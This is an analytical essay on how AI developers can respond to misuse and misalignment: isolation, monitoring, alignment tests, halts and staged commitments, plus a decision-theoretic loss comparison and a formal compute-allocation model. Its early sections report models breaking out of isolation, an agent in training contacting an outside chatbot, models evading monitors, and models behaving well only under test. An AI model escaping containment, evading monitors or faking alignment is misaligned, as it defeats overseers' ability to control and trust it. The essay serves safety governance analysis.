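Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that a model can reach, and monitoring alerts people when the model does something suspicious. Together they are the main defense against misalignment during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers, and monitors all use of frontier models in research and inside the company.

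Both measures also help against misuse by thieves and employees. After release, isolation no longer protects against customers, but monitoring still can.

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers. The company also reports that better isolation brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By mid-August, several weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, many research jobs were still on hold until they could move to more secure systems.

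Detecting a problem is only useful if someone then acts. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but in September most of the delay came after a person had started checking.

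Pausing by default helps with this. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical barrier should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping when unsure matters most in a fast takeoff, when a large group of agents could do a great deal in two hours.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's monitoring but rejects it as a medium- or long-term solution, because models that keep trying to escape will get better at escaping. This objection is strong, since some of OpenAI's newer models are already better at evading monitors in tests. Monitoring is probably most valuable in a slow misalignment scenario, where people can study each failure and strengthen the system before more capable models arrive. In a fast takeoff, it may give people only a little more time.

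For models that can automate research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people as well as models. It also recommends controls that would keep even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Such controls would help against a small group trying to seize power with AI, a danger outside the four scenarios. But this is one of the recommendations Anthropic does not promise to follow unconditionally.

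### Testing alignment before internal use

Before a model leaves isolation for everyday work at OpenAI, staff test whether it behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real programming sessions to see what the new model would do. Replays look more like ordinary work than invented scenarios do, so a model may be less likely to recognize them as tests.

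Alignment tests are useful in a slow misalignment scenario, because a developer can find a problem before giving the model access to its systems. They do little against misuse, since an obedient model can still help a criminal. If the tests already exist, running them might take days or weeks. In a fast takeoff, a new model could replace the tested one soon afterward, and a capable model might behave well only during the test.

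A test before internal use also comes too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, therefore calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that making such arguments as rigorous for AI will be hard.

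### Moving computing power to safety research

More computing power for safety research can lead to better filters, monitoring and training methods, so in principle it helps in every scenario. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after the break-in. The company also put safety and alignment work first when it began moving research jobs to its more secure systems.

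A company can reassign chips to safety research in days, but useful results may take months or years and are not guaranteed. This response therefore works best in the slow scenarios. In the fast ones, a developer that waits for a trigger will probably get its results too late. A false alarm does limited damage, because the company loses some progress on its products but keeps whatever the safety researchers learn.

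AI might shorten the wait. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. But if the danger is misalignment, the company would depend on models it has reason to distrust. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

### Disclosure and outside review

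Disclosure lets other companies learn from an incident, and outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a company has missed or would like to ignore. Both help most in the slow scenarios, where there is time to use the lessons. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an expert would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The process can take up to five weeks, which is a trivial share of a ten-year takeoff but about a fifth of a six-month one.

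Secrecy about security helps protect the weights, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the protection works. One solution is to bring reviewers inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and safeguards. They work in a secure environment at the company under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The public still can't see most of the evidence, so it has to trust the reviewers. That is better than having to trust only the company, provided the reviewers are free to publish an unfavorable conclusion.

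### Delaying or halting work

A developer can delay a release, stop a training run or shut down a model already in use. Any of these can take effect quickly, and in a fast misalignment scenario a halt may be the only response that still works if the developer has prepared nothing else. A halt stops the developer's own model from becoming more capable and gives people time to investigate. It doesn't make the model safe, so the developer has to use the time well.

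A halt by one company helps against misuse only until criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. It adds that the true gap is probably wider, because leading companies don't always release their best models. Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

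Other estimates are similar. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

Downloadable models are already capable enough to cause harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. No company can prevent this kind of misuse by withholding its own models.

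If a company that leads in cybersecurity withholds a new model for a year, criminals could still download a model of similar ability after six or seven months, assuming the recent lag continues. The rest of the year would then add little protection. A rival's release could shorten those six or seven months. Withholding the model could also lengthen them somewhat, if other developers would otherwise have trained their own models on its answers.

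A delay of a few months can still be useful. Four months is about 7 percent of a five-year takeoff but a third of a one-year takeoff. In a fast misuse scenario, a delay this long could give defenders a large share of all the time they get, and it would be more useful if they could use the withheld model to repair software.

A halt protects people from a developer's own misaligned model however fast its rivals move, but a rival's model might be misaligned too. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the responsible one loses its ability to do useful safety research. It therefore promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, and when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own precautions fall short of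 theirs, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

This argument is much stronger against a year-long halt than against a two-week one. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and used the time to find the cause and add two independent layers of protection. These pauses are short compared with a lag of several months, though a close rival with a closed model could still gain from them.

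Coordination would make longer halts more useful. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a December news analysis, describes an OpenAI proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass the check.

### How the responses compare

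The table assumes that a developer carries out each response competently but starts only when a trigger fires.

| Response | Slow misuse | Fast misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misalignment | Time to put in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Good against theft | Very valuable, but hard to finish in time | Some help, by making it harder for a model to copy itself out | Some help, if ready | Months, or over a year for the strongest security | Engineering work and slower research |
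| Filtering requests | Strong | Good until a jailbreak spreads | Little | Little | Weeks to months | Honest users lose useful answers |
| Limiting access | Good until similar models appear | Good for a few months | Harmful if internal reliance grows | Harmful if internal reliance grows | Days, plus months for vetting | Lost sales and benefits |
| Isolation and monitoring | Some help, mainly against insiders and thieves | Some help, mainly against insiders and thieves | Strong | Good until models can evade them | Weeks to start, months to finish | About 20 percent more computing power for monitoring, plus delays |
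| Alignment tests before internal use | Little | Little | Good | Weak, since results may mislead or go out of date | Days to weeks if the tests exist | Delay and possible false confidence |
| Computing power for safety research | Helps later | Probably too late | Good over several years | Probably too late | Days to move, months or years for results | Slower work on new capabilities |
| Disclosure and outside review | Good | Some help | Good | Weak if reviews take weeks | About five weeks for a review | Staff time and possible leaks |
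| Delay or halt | Helps for a few months at most | Valuable for a few months | Good for studying a problem | Strong, if the trigger fires in time | Seconds to days | Very high if it lasts long |

No response in the table is strong in every column, so a robust commitment needs to combine several. Filters, isolation and monitoring together cover both kinds of danger, and strong weight security helps with both. The commitment can also include a halt for cases where the other measures fail or aren't ready.

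### Staged responses or a single halt?

A developer could promise a single halt near the dangerous level, or a series of responses that starts with light measures and ends with a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already uses stages, with its Critical threshold adding to what its High threshold requires. Anthropic has just one threshold for automated research, but says that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

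The main argument for stages is that a false alarm causes little disruption when the first response is mild, so the developer can set the first trigger early. If the only response is a halt, the developer has a reason to set the trigger as late as possible and to dispute the result when it fires. Stages also let staff find faults in a safeguard before they depend on it.

But in a fast takeoff, the later stages may come too late, much as the gradual interest-rate rule in the Federal Reserve simulation reacted too slowly to a recession. Suppose a developer sets three triggers at 20, 12 and 4 points below the dangerous level on Epoch AI's index, and each trigger starts work on a safeguard that takes three months to build. If scores rise by 14 points a year, they rise by 3.5 points in three months, so every safeguard is ready in time, the last with half a point to spare. If scores rise by 70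 points a year, they rise by 17.5 points in three months, so only the first safeguard is ready before scores reach the dangerous level.

A halt that takes one day would use up only about 0.2 points at the fast pace, so a single halt set 4 points below the dangerous level would come in time, but with little room for error. If the test overestimates the distance to the dangerous level by 5 points, the single halt would come one point too late, while the first of the three stages would still begin 15 points before that level.

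A developer can keep most of the advantages of stages by building all the safeguards as soon as the first trigger fires and switching them on later. In the example, if the developer has enough staff to build all three safeguards at the same time, they are ready 2.5 points before the dangerous level, even at the fast pace. The developer should also promise to skip stages when progress speeds up, and to halt if a model reaches a trigger before the matching safeguard is ready.

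The stages also have to differ in kind. The middle of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes models that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read their reasoning. A developer that responded to such a model only with more monitoring would be relying on a safeguard the model can already defeat. The developer should instead restrict what the model can access, or stop using the model.

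The final stage needs a clear condition for resuming development. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has "specified" the necessary safeguards and security standards. Specifying a standard is much easier than meeting it. OpenAI's framework separately requires safeguards during development, but a promise to stay halted until those safeguards work would be harder to misread.

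After a serious incident, it is best to stop first and then relax the restrictions in stages. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused the research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then decided job by job what could safely resume. This suits fast misalignment because the protection is in place before anyone fully understands the problem. If the incident turns out to be minor, the developer can limit its losses by restarting the safest jobs first.

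## How would four sample commitments compare across the four scenarios?

A developer has to choose triggers and responses together, so this example compares four complete commitments across the four scenarios, much as Levin and Williams tested their interest-rate rules in three models of the economy. The losses are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Each loss combines the harm AI does with the useful work the commitment holds back, so a commitment can score badly on either count. A loss of zero would mean that AI does no harm and the commitment holds back no useful work.

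### The four commitments

Under commitment A, the developer tests each model before public release and restricts who may use it. This works well against criminals and costs little, but it does nothing about a model that causes harm inside the company. The loss therefore rises to 40 in the slow misalignment scenario, where staff catch many early cases, and to 90 in the fast misalignment scenario, where they don't.

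Under B, the developer tests each model before its own staff use it, then isolates and monitors it. B has the lowest loss in slow misalignment. It does worse against misuse because customers face fewer safeguards and the isolation and monitoring still take money and time.

Under C, the developer halts at the first warning of either danger. C does best in fast misalignment, but its loss there is still 30 because the warning may come late. In slow misuse, the developer keeps stopping over minor crimes while the criminals switch to other models.

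Under commitment D, the developer prepares for both dangers and introduces its responses in stages, starting at a safety margin. This has some downside in every scenario, and in a fast takeoff the later stages are ready only just in time.

| Commitment | Slow misuse | Fast misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: test before release, restrict use | 10 | 16 | 40 | 90 |
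| B: test before internal use, contain and monitor | 24 | 30 | 14 | 36 |
| C: halt at the first warning | 40 | 28 | 36 | 30 |
| D: staged responses to both dangers | 14 | 20 | 18 | 42 |

### Applying the three criteria

If each scenario has a probability of 25 percent, the average losses are:

- A: (10 + 16 + 40 + 90) ÷ 4 = 39
- B: (24 + 30 + 14 + 36) ÷ 4 = 26
- C: (40 + 28 + 36 + 30) ÷ 4 = 33.5
- D: (14 + 20 + 18 + 42) ÷ 4 = 23.5

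D therefore has the lowest average loss. The largest losses are 90 for A, 36 for B, 40 for C and 42 for D, so B is the minimax choice.

For minimax regret, we subtract the lowest loss in each column (10, 16, 14 and 30, respectively) from the other losses in that column. The next table shows these differences, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Commitment | Slow misuse | Fast misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misalignment | Largest shortfall |
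|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 26 (186%) | 60 (200%) | 60 |
| B | 14 (140%) | 14 (88%) | 0 | 6 (20%) | 14 |
| C | 30 (300%) | 12 (75%) | 22 (157%) | 0 | 30 |
| D | 4 (40%) | 4 (25%) | 4 (29%) | 12 (40%) | 12 |

D has the smallest maximum shortfall, so it ranks first on two of the three criteria even though it isn't the best commitment in any scenario. Its worst relative loss is 40 percent, which would be satisfactory by the economists' yardstick, while B's is 140 percent.

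B is the better choice under minimax because its largest loss is six points lower than D's. But minimax doesn't count D's ten-point advantage in each of the misuse scenarios. Kuester and Wieland proposed a mixture that accounts for both, with a weight of e on the largest loss and 1 − e on the average loss. D then scores 23.5 + 18.5e and B scores 26 + 10e. The two are equal when e is about 0.29, so B is better for a developer that puts more weight than that on the largest loss.

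A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which commitment comes first. Suppose a fifth commitment has a loss of 20 in fast misalignment and 80 in every other scenario. Nobody would choose it, since its largest shortfall is 70. But the best available loss in fast misalignment is now 20, which raises D's largest shortfall to 22 and B's to 16, so B now comes first. A developer that relies on regret should check whether its choice depends on an option it would never adopt.

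### Finding where the choice flips

The averages assumed that the four scenarios were equally likely, which is hard to defend. A method called robust decision making avoids relying on any one set of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert describes its aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

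Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers simulated the policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions that fitted theory and past data, and looked for policies with low regret. They then mapped how the better policy depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about how people learn about new technologies and how costs fall with adoption. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high. People who disagreed about the exact probabilities could use the map to see whether their disagreement affected which policy was better.

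The same can be done by hand for the four commitments. Let p be the probability of fast misalignment, and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. The average losses of B and D are then:

- B: (1 − p) × (24 + 30 + 14) ÷ 3 + 36p = 22.67 + 13.33p
- D: (1 − p) × (14 + 20 + 18) ÷ 3 + 42p = 17.33 + 24.67p

They are equal when 5.33 = 11.33p, or p = 0.47, so B has the lower average if the probability of fast misalignment is above 47 percent. Above 67 percent, C has a lower average than B. The table includes two more such calculations, one for each of the disputes behind the four scenarios.

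| What people disagree about | Probability | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast misalignment, with the other three scenarios equally likely | Below 47% | D |
| | 47% to 67% | B |
| | Above 67% | C |
| Misuse instead of misalignment, with both speeds equally likely | Below 33% | B |
| | 33% to 90% | D |
| | Above 90% | A |
| Fast instead of slow takeoff, with both dangers equally likely | Below 92% | D |
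| | Above 92% | C |

With these losses, a board that considers misuse and misalignment equally likely hardly needs to settle the dispute about takeoff speed, because it could choose D whether it put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 percent or 90 percent. The dispute about the kind of danger matters more. A director who thinks misuse is 40 percent likely should prefer D, and one who thinks it is 30 percent likely should prefer B. A is the best choice only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the danger is misuse.

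Lempert's group often looks for the option that does well enough in the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust satisficing and compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If four directors, each convinced of a different scenario, voted only for their favorite commitment, A would win with two votes, despite having the worst loss in the table. B and C would get one each, and D none. If the directors instead approved every commitment with a relative loss of 50 percent or less, D would win with four votes, A and B would get two each, and C would get one.

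But Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting futures implicitly brings in probabilities, because it treats every future on the list as equally important. The worry is justified here. If someone splits fast misalignment into three versions, each with the same losses as the original, there are six scenarios, and B's average is 29.3 while D's is 29.7. B then comes first only because someone described one danger in more detail. Reporting the point at which the choice flips reduces this problem, since readers can apply their own probabilities, but they still have to choose them.

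### If the later stages come too late

D's loss of 42 in fast misalignment assumes that every safeguard is ready in time. If the later stages came too late, the loss might be, say, 150. D could then do worse than A, which loses 90, because the company might trust its plan and give its models more access than it would have without one.

D's average rises to (14 + 20 + 18 + 150) ÷ 4 = 50.5, its largest shortfall rises to 120, and its worst relative loss rises to 400 percent. The worst relative losses of A, B and C are still 200, 140 and 300 percent. None of the four commitments is now robust by the economists' standard, because none stays within 100 percent of the best in every scenario.

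B is now first on all three criteria. Whether it is good enough depends on whether shortfalls are measured in percentages or points. Its 140 percent shortfall looks unacceptable, but it is 14 points on a base of 10. D's largest shortfall in the original example was 12 points, which looked satisfactory at 40 percent because the base was 30. This problem with percentages led Kuester and Wieland to look at absolute losses. A developer that cares about total harm could reasonably accept B.

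Counting acceptable scenarios would be a worse way to compare the commitments. At a limit of 50 percent, D is still acceptable in three scenarios and B in only two, so D ranks above B even though D fails disastrously in the fourth. Anyone using such a count should also limit how badly a commitment may fail.

The change also makes takeoff speed matter far more. If misuse and misalignment are equally likely, B now overtakes D once the probability of a fast takeoff is just over 5 percent. Even Ege Erdil's estimate of a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is well above that.

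A partial failure is enough for D to lose its lead. With equal weights, D has a lower average loss than B only if its loss in fast misalignment is below 52, and a smaller maximum shortfall only if that loss is below 44. The original loss was 42, so an increase of just over two points would give B the smaller maximum shortfall. If the stages are sometimes ready (a loss of 42) and sometimes late (a loss of 150), they have to be ready at least 91 percent of the time for D to keep its lead on average loss.

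The case for D depends on whether a company can get its safeguards working quickly enough in a fast takeoff. A company can learn something about this by rehearsing. An automatic halt for models whose capabilities outpace their safeguards should also keep the loss well below 150, if the trigger works.

### AI has no estimated models and no long record

Unlike the economists' losses, the losses in this example came from nowhere, so a critic might conclude that developers should wait for proper models.

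Kuester and Wieland faced a similar objection about the euro area, where every available model failed to match the data in some respect. They replied that policymakers can't discard all their models and put off decisions until better ones arrive. AI companies are in the same position, because releasing an AI model without a commitment is also a choice. People have to state their assumptions to produce even rough numbers, and the flip points show which assumptions deserve the most work.

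Researchers have begun to produce better estimates of misuse risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate four quantities for each kind of cyberattack: how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If 100 groups each try five times a year, with a 2 percent chance of success and $10 million in damage per success, the expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100 million a year. An AI model that raised the chance of success to 4 percent would double the expected damage.

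Because there is so little data on harm from AI, experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. They also judge how the quantities would change if a model reached a certain score on a test. A computer then draws thousands of values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible damage. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to a set of attack scenarios and identifies which quantities contribute most to the uncertainty.

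Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks and describe quantitative risk modeling for AI as "still in its infancy". Experts can base their estimates for cyberattacks on past attacks, but there are no historical data for alignment failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) therefore recommends expert judgment for these failures and suggests updating it as evidence comes in from new models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how risk models can be comprehensive when some dangers have so little history.

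*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to fill part of this gap by combining separate warning signs into one measure. Across 13 frontier models, it found systematic differences in risk that capability alone could not explain. The measure could help a developer decide which model to watch more closely. But it doesn't give the probability or size of a catastrophe, which are needed for the fast misalignment column, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested could distort the results.

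D's average loss is 2.5 points lower than B's, so D's lead disappears if every loss for D is 1.25 points too low and every loss for B is 1.25 points too high. Nobody can estimate losses this precisely, so the example can't settle the choice between B and D. But D's lead over A would hold with errors of up to 7.75 points in each loss, because A does so badly in both misalignment scenarios.

AI's lack of a historical record is a harder problem. Levin and Williams could base their yardstick on 1970s inflation, but AI has nothing comparable. Lempert's method doesn't supply a yardstick either because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, it doesn't specify how small a regret has to be. They add that nobody can yet show from experience that robust satisficing leads to good long-term results, because those results lie in the future.

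This problem should shrink over time in the slow misuse scenario. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and that damage doesn't appear, its makers can find out what they got wrong. In the fast misalignment scenario, there may be no chance to check the model, so the problem remains.

### Nobody agrees on what counts as a loss

A single number for loss depends on an unstated judgment about how much a delayed medicine or a frustrated biologist matters compared with a cyberattack. The economists Levin and Williams explain that they had a similar problem. They could not convert their losses into a common measure of people's welfare because the backward-looking model lacks enough detail about households. They tried a range of weights instead, and an AI developer can do the same.

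Suppose that the burdens of each commitment, such as delays and blocked requests, make up 4 points of A's average loss, 12 of B's, 22 of C's and 8 of D's. These figures are invented too. The rest is harm from AI. If w is the weight on the burdens, the average losses are:

- A: 35 + 4w
- B: 14 + 12w
- C: 11.5 + 22w
- D: 15.5 + 8w

At w = 1, these are the original averages. D has the lowest average when w is between about 0.4 and 4.9. The best choice is C when w is under 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and about 0.4, and A when it is above about 4.9. People can therefore disagree about the weights by a factor of ten and still choose the same commitment.

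The best choice also depends on who weighs the burdens against the harm. A company bears most of the burdens itself, through lost sales and slower research, but other people suffer most of the harm. If the company counts the burdens in full but only a tenth of the harm, it is in effect setting w to 10, which makes A its best choice, even though A is the worst of the four for everyone else, with w at 1.

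Measuring a single outcome avoids the need for weights. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* defines regret as the increase in the probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule. This measure is clear, but it leaves out the burdens, so somebody has to limit them separately.

Trying many weights works as long as the reasonable ones lead to the same choice. If they don't, the dispute is about values, and calculation can't resolve it. The European Central Bank had some help choosing weights, because a treaty made stable prices its main goal. AI companies have no comparable mandate for weighing their customers' convenience against the safety of strangers.

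### A catastrophe is not a bad year of inflation

The economists measure loss as an average over many quarters, and a country can recover from a bad quarter. Averaging seems wrong for comparing AI commitments, because no later success would make up for people permanently losing control of AI.

One reply is to give the catastrophe more weight. With equal probabilities, D has the lowest average loss using the table's figures. B becomes best once the losses in fast misalignment count 2.7 times as much, and C becomes best once they count six times as much. The figure of 2.7 is equivalent to the earlier flip point of 47 percent, the probability at which fast misalignment is 2.7 times as likely as each of the other scenarios. A board therefore doesn't have to agree on probability and severity separately, because only their product affects the choice.

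A developer can also set a limit on losses before averaging them. If it rejects every commitment with a loss above 50 in any scenario, A drops out, and D still has the lowest average of the rest. With the late stages, D drops out too, and B is the best of those left. The economists' method already has such a limit, because a rule that makes one economy unstable has an unlimited loss there, and all three criteria reject it. But the developer has to justify the limit it chooses, since a limit of 40 would also reject the original D.

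Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a smaller version of the problem. In their computer model, people add pollution to a lake without knowing how much will tip it into a damaged state that may be permanent. They compared maximizing expected benefit, applying the precautionary principle, and three robust approaches. The robust approaches were to give up some of the best performance to depend less on assumptions, to do well enough in many futures, and to keep options open, and all three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins suggest that these strategies can be preferable to the one that maximizes expected benefit if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from.

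The lake is a good comparison for AI because in both cases the danger lies beyond an unknown threshold. Its lesson about options also applies to AI, for instance as a reason to be careful about publishing a model's weights. This section compares only four commitments, and a version of D with an automatic halt might do better than any of them.

But a lake is one of many, and its loss is limited. If someone regards human extinction as infinitely bad, and every commitment leaves some chance of it, all four averages are infinite and can't be ranked. That person would have to choose whatever makes extinction least likely, even if the improvement were tiny and the sacrifice enormous. Anyone who finds this unreasonable has to put a finite number on how bad extinction is, and there is no agreed way to do so. A limit on losses would reject every commitment, so this part of the objection has no good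 answer yet.

### The scenario that matters may be missing

Levin and Williams admit that their three models are "only a tiny subset" of the possible descriptions of the American economy. A few years later, central banks ran into a limit that much of the earlier research had underestimated. They can't push interest rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Levin and Williams mention this limit as one reason for penalizing large swings in the interest rate, but their rule sets no floor on the rate.

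In the financial crisis, interest rates hit their lower limit. Using simulations, Williams (2009) estimated in *Heeding Daedalus* that cutting rates by another 4 percentage points would have limited the rise in unemployment, and that being unable to do so cost the United States $1.8 trillion in lost output. He had co-written the robustness study six years earlier.

Chung, Laforte and colleagues (2012) explain in *Have We Underestimated the Likelihood and Severity of Zero Lower Bound Events?* why earlier research had understated the danger of interest rates falling to near zero. That research had ignored uncertainty about the models' parameters and about quantities that nobody can observe directly, and it had relied too much on the calm decades before the crisis. Some of its models also could not produce a long period of rates near zero. Running those models with more random shocks would not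 have revealed the problem.

Once someone has thought of a new scenario, a developer can work out how far apart the losses in it would have to be for B or C to overtake D. D's losses in the four scenarios add up to 94, B's to 104 and C's to 134. With five equally weighted scenarios, B overtakes D if its loss in the fifth is more than 10 points lower than D's, and C does if its loss is more than 40 points lower. A seizure of power by a company's leaders might create such a gap if D's security helped them.

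Robust decision making includes a search for such gaps. After choosing a policy, analysts return to the assumptions they had set aside and use a computer to search them for cases in which the policy fails. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating tens of thousands of scenarios for AI governance in this way. Its author knew of nobody doing this yet. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks built on the same basic model, they could all miss the same thing, as the economists with four similar models did.

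A commitment that works in many known scenarios may be more likely to avoid disaster in one the developer hasn't identified. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether to accept this argument. The argument is plausible if the unknown scenario resembles the known ones, but much weaker if the known scenarios share a false assumption.

The best remaining protection is to make commitments open to revision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand what works, and respond quickly as conditions change. An AI company could promise to add scenarios and repeat the comparison after every serious incident. This would do little in a fast takeoff. It would also give the company regular opportunities to weaken its commitment, unless it needed outside approval to remove a safeguard.

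## What do formal models say about fixing the rules of AI development in advance?

The losses used to compare the four sample commitments were guesses. A few economists have instead written equations for how AI advances and how danger accumulates, then worked out which rules do best. The paper closest to the tests of interest-rate rules is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), by Li Gan of Texas A&M University. Gan studies how a developer should divide its computing power, and how much a regulator loses by fixing the division before anyone knows how well safety research works.

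The numbers come largely from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing American AI development. The group, whose members include Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, offers four options:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research
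- a ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training
- a limit on each company's risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors

The group thinks the risk limit would be best if regulators carried it out well, because a company would benefit from slowing down only when doing so made it safer. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgments, and companies and governments might pressure them.

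The AI Futures Project assumed, for example, that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the risk limit would reduce this chance to about 40 percent. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. The group says it is "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's results therefore depend on these judgments and are not forecasts.

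### How danger builds up in Gan's model

In one model, a developer splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator chooses the split that minimizes the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. The split can reduce service to customers only by a set amount, and it can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival might then overtake the developer.

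Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows according to

rate of progress = φ(F) × (x·K)^ε

K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold during takeoff because better models do research faster. In the main scenario ε is ½, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29 percent at any given capability and date. But takeoff lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because the slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

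Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

rate of learning = σ(F) × y(s)

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, σ(F) is the productivity of that research, and y(s) is how learning depends on the share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a developer learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

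The danger at any moment is

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the risk of having a model of capability F in use for a month, and k(F) is the risk of each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If a developer takes twice as long to cross the same range of capability, the monthly risk accumulates for twice as long, but the risk from the steps stays the same. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk, so what researchers learn early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff.

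Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total risk of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. A year of safety research multiplies that risk by 0.356, which leaves 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018. The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance.

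The model is weak here because the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure was for a whole system of risk limits. Gan acknowledges that attributing it to a pause makes safety research look productive.

### Who should give up computing power, and when

At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. If any extra computing power for safety comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, development slows. This gives safety researchers more time to learn, but people are exposed to the risks of existing models for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones.

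The better source of computing power for extra safety work depends on how much of the developer's computing power customers can use once takeoff ends. If they can use more than 63.5 percent, they lose a lot from delay, and the computing power for safety should come out of the customers' share. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

Takeoff speed hardly affects this. The threshold is 60.6 percent for a nine-month takeoff and 60.9 percent for a 36-month one. In a longer takeoff, each cut to research causes more delay, but customers who give up computing power also go without it for longer. In Gan's two main cases, customers can eventually use 95 or 45 percent, and the answer in each is the same at all three speeds. People who disagree about takeoff speed could therefore agree on who should give up computing power, if they accepted the rest of the model.

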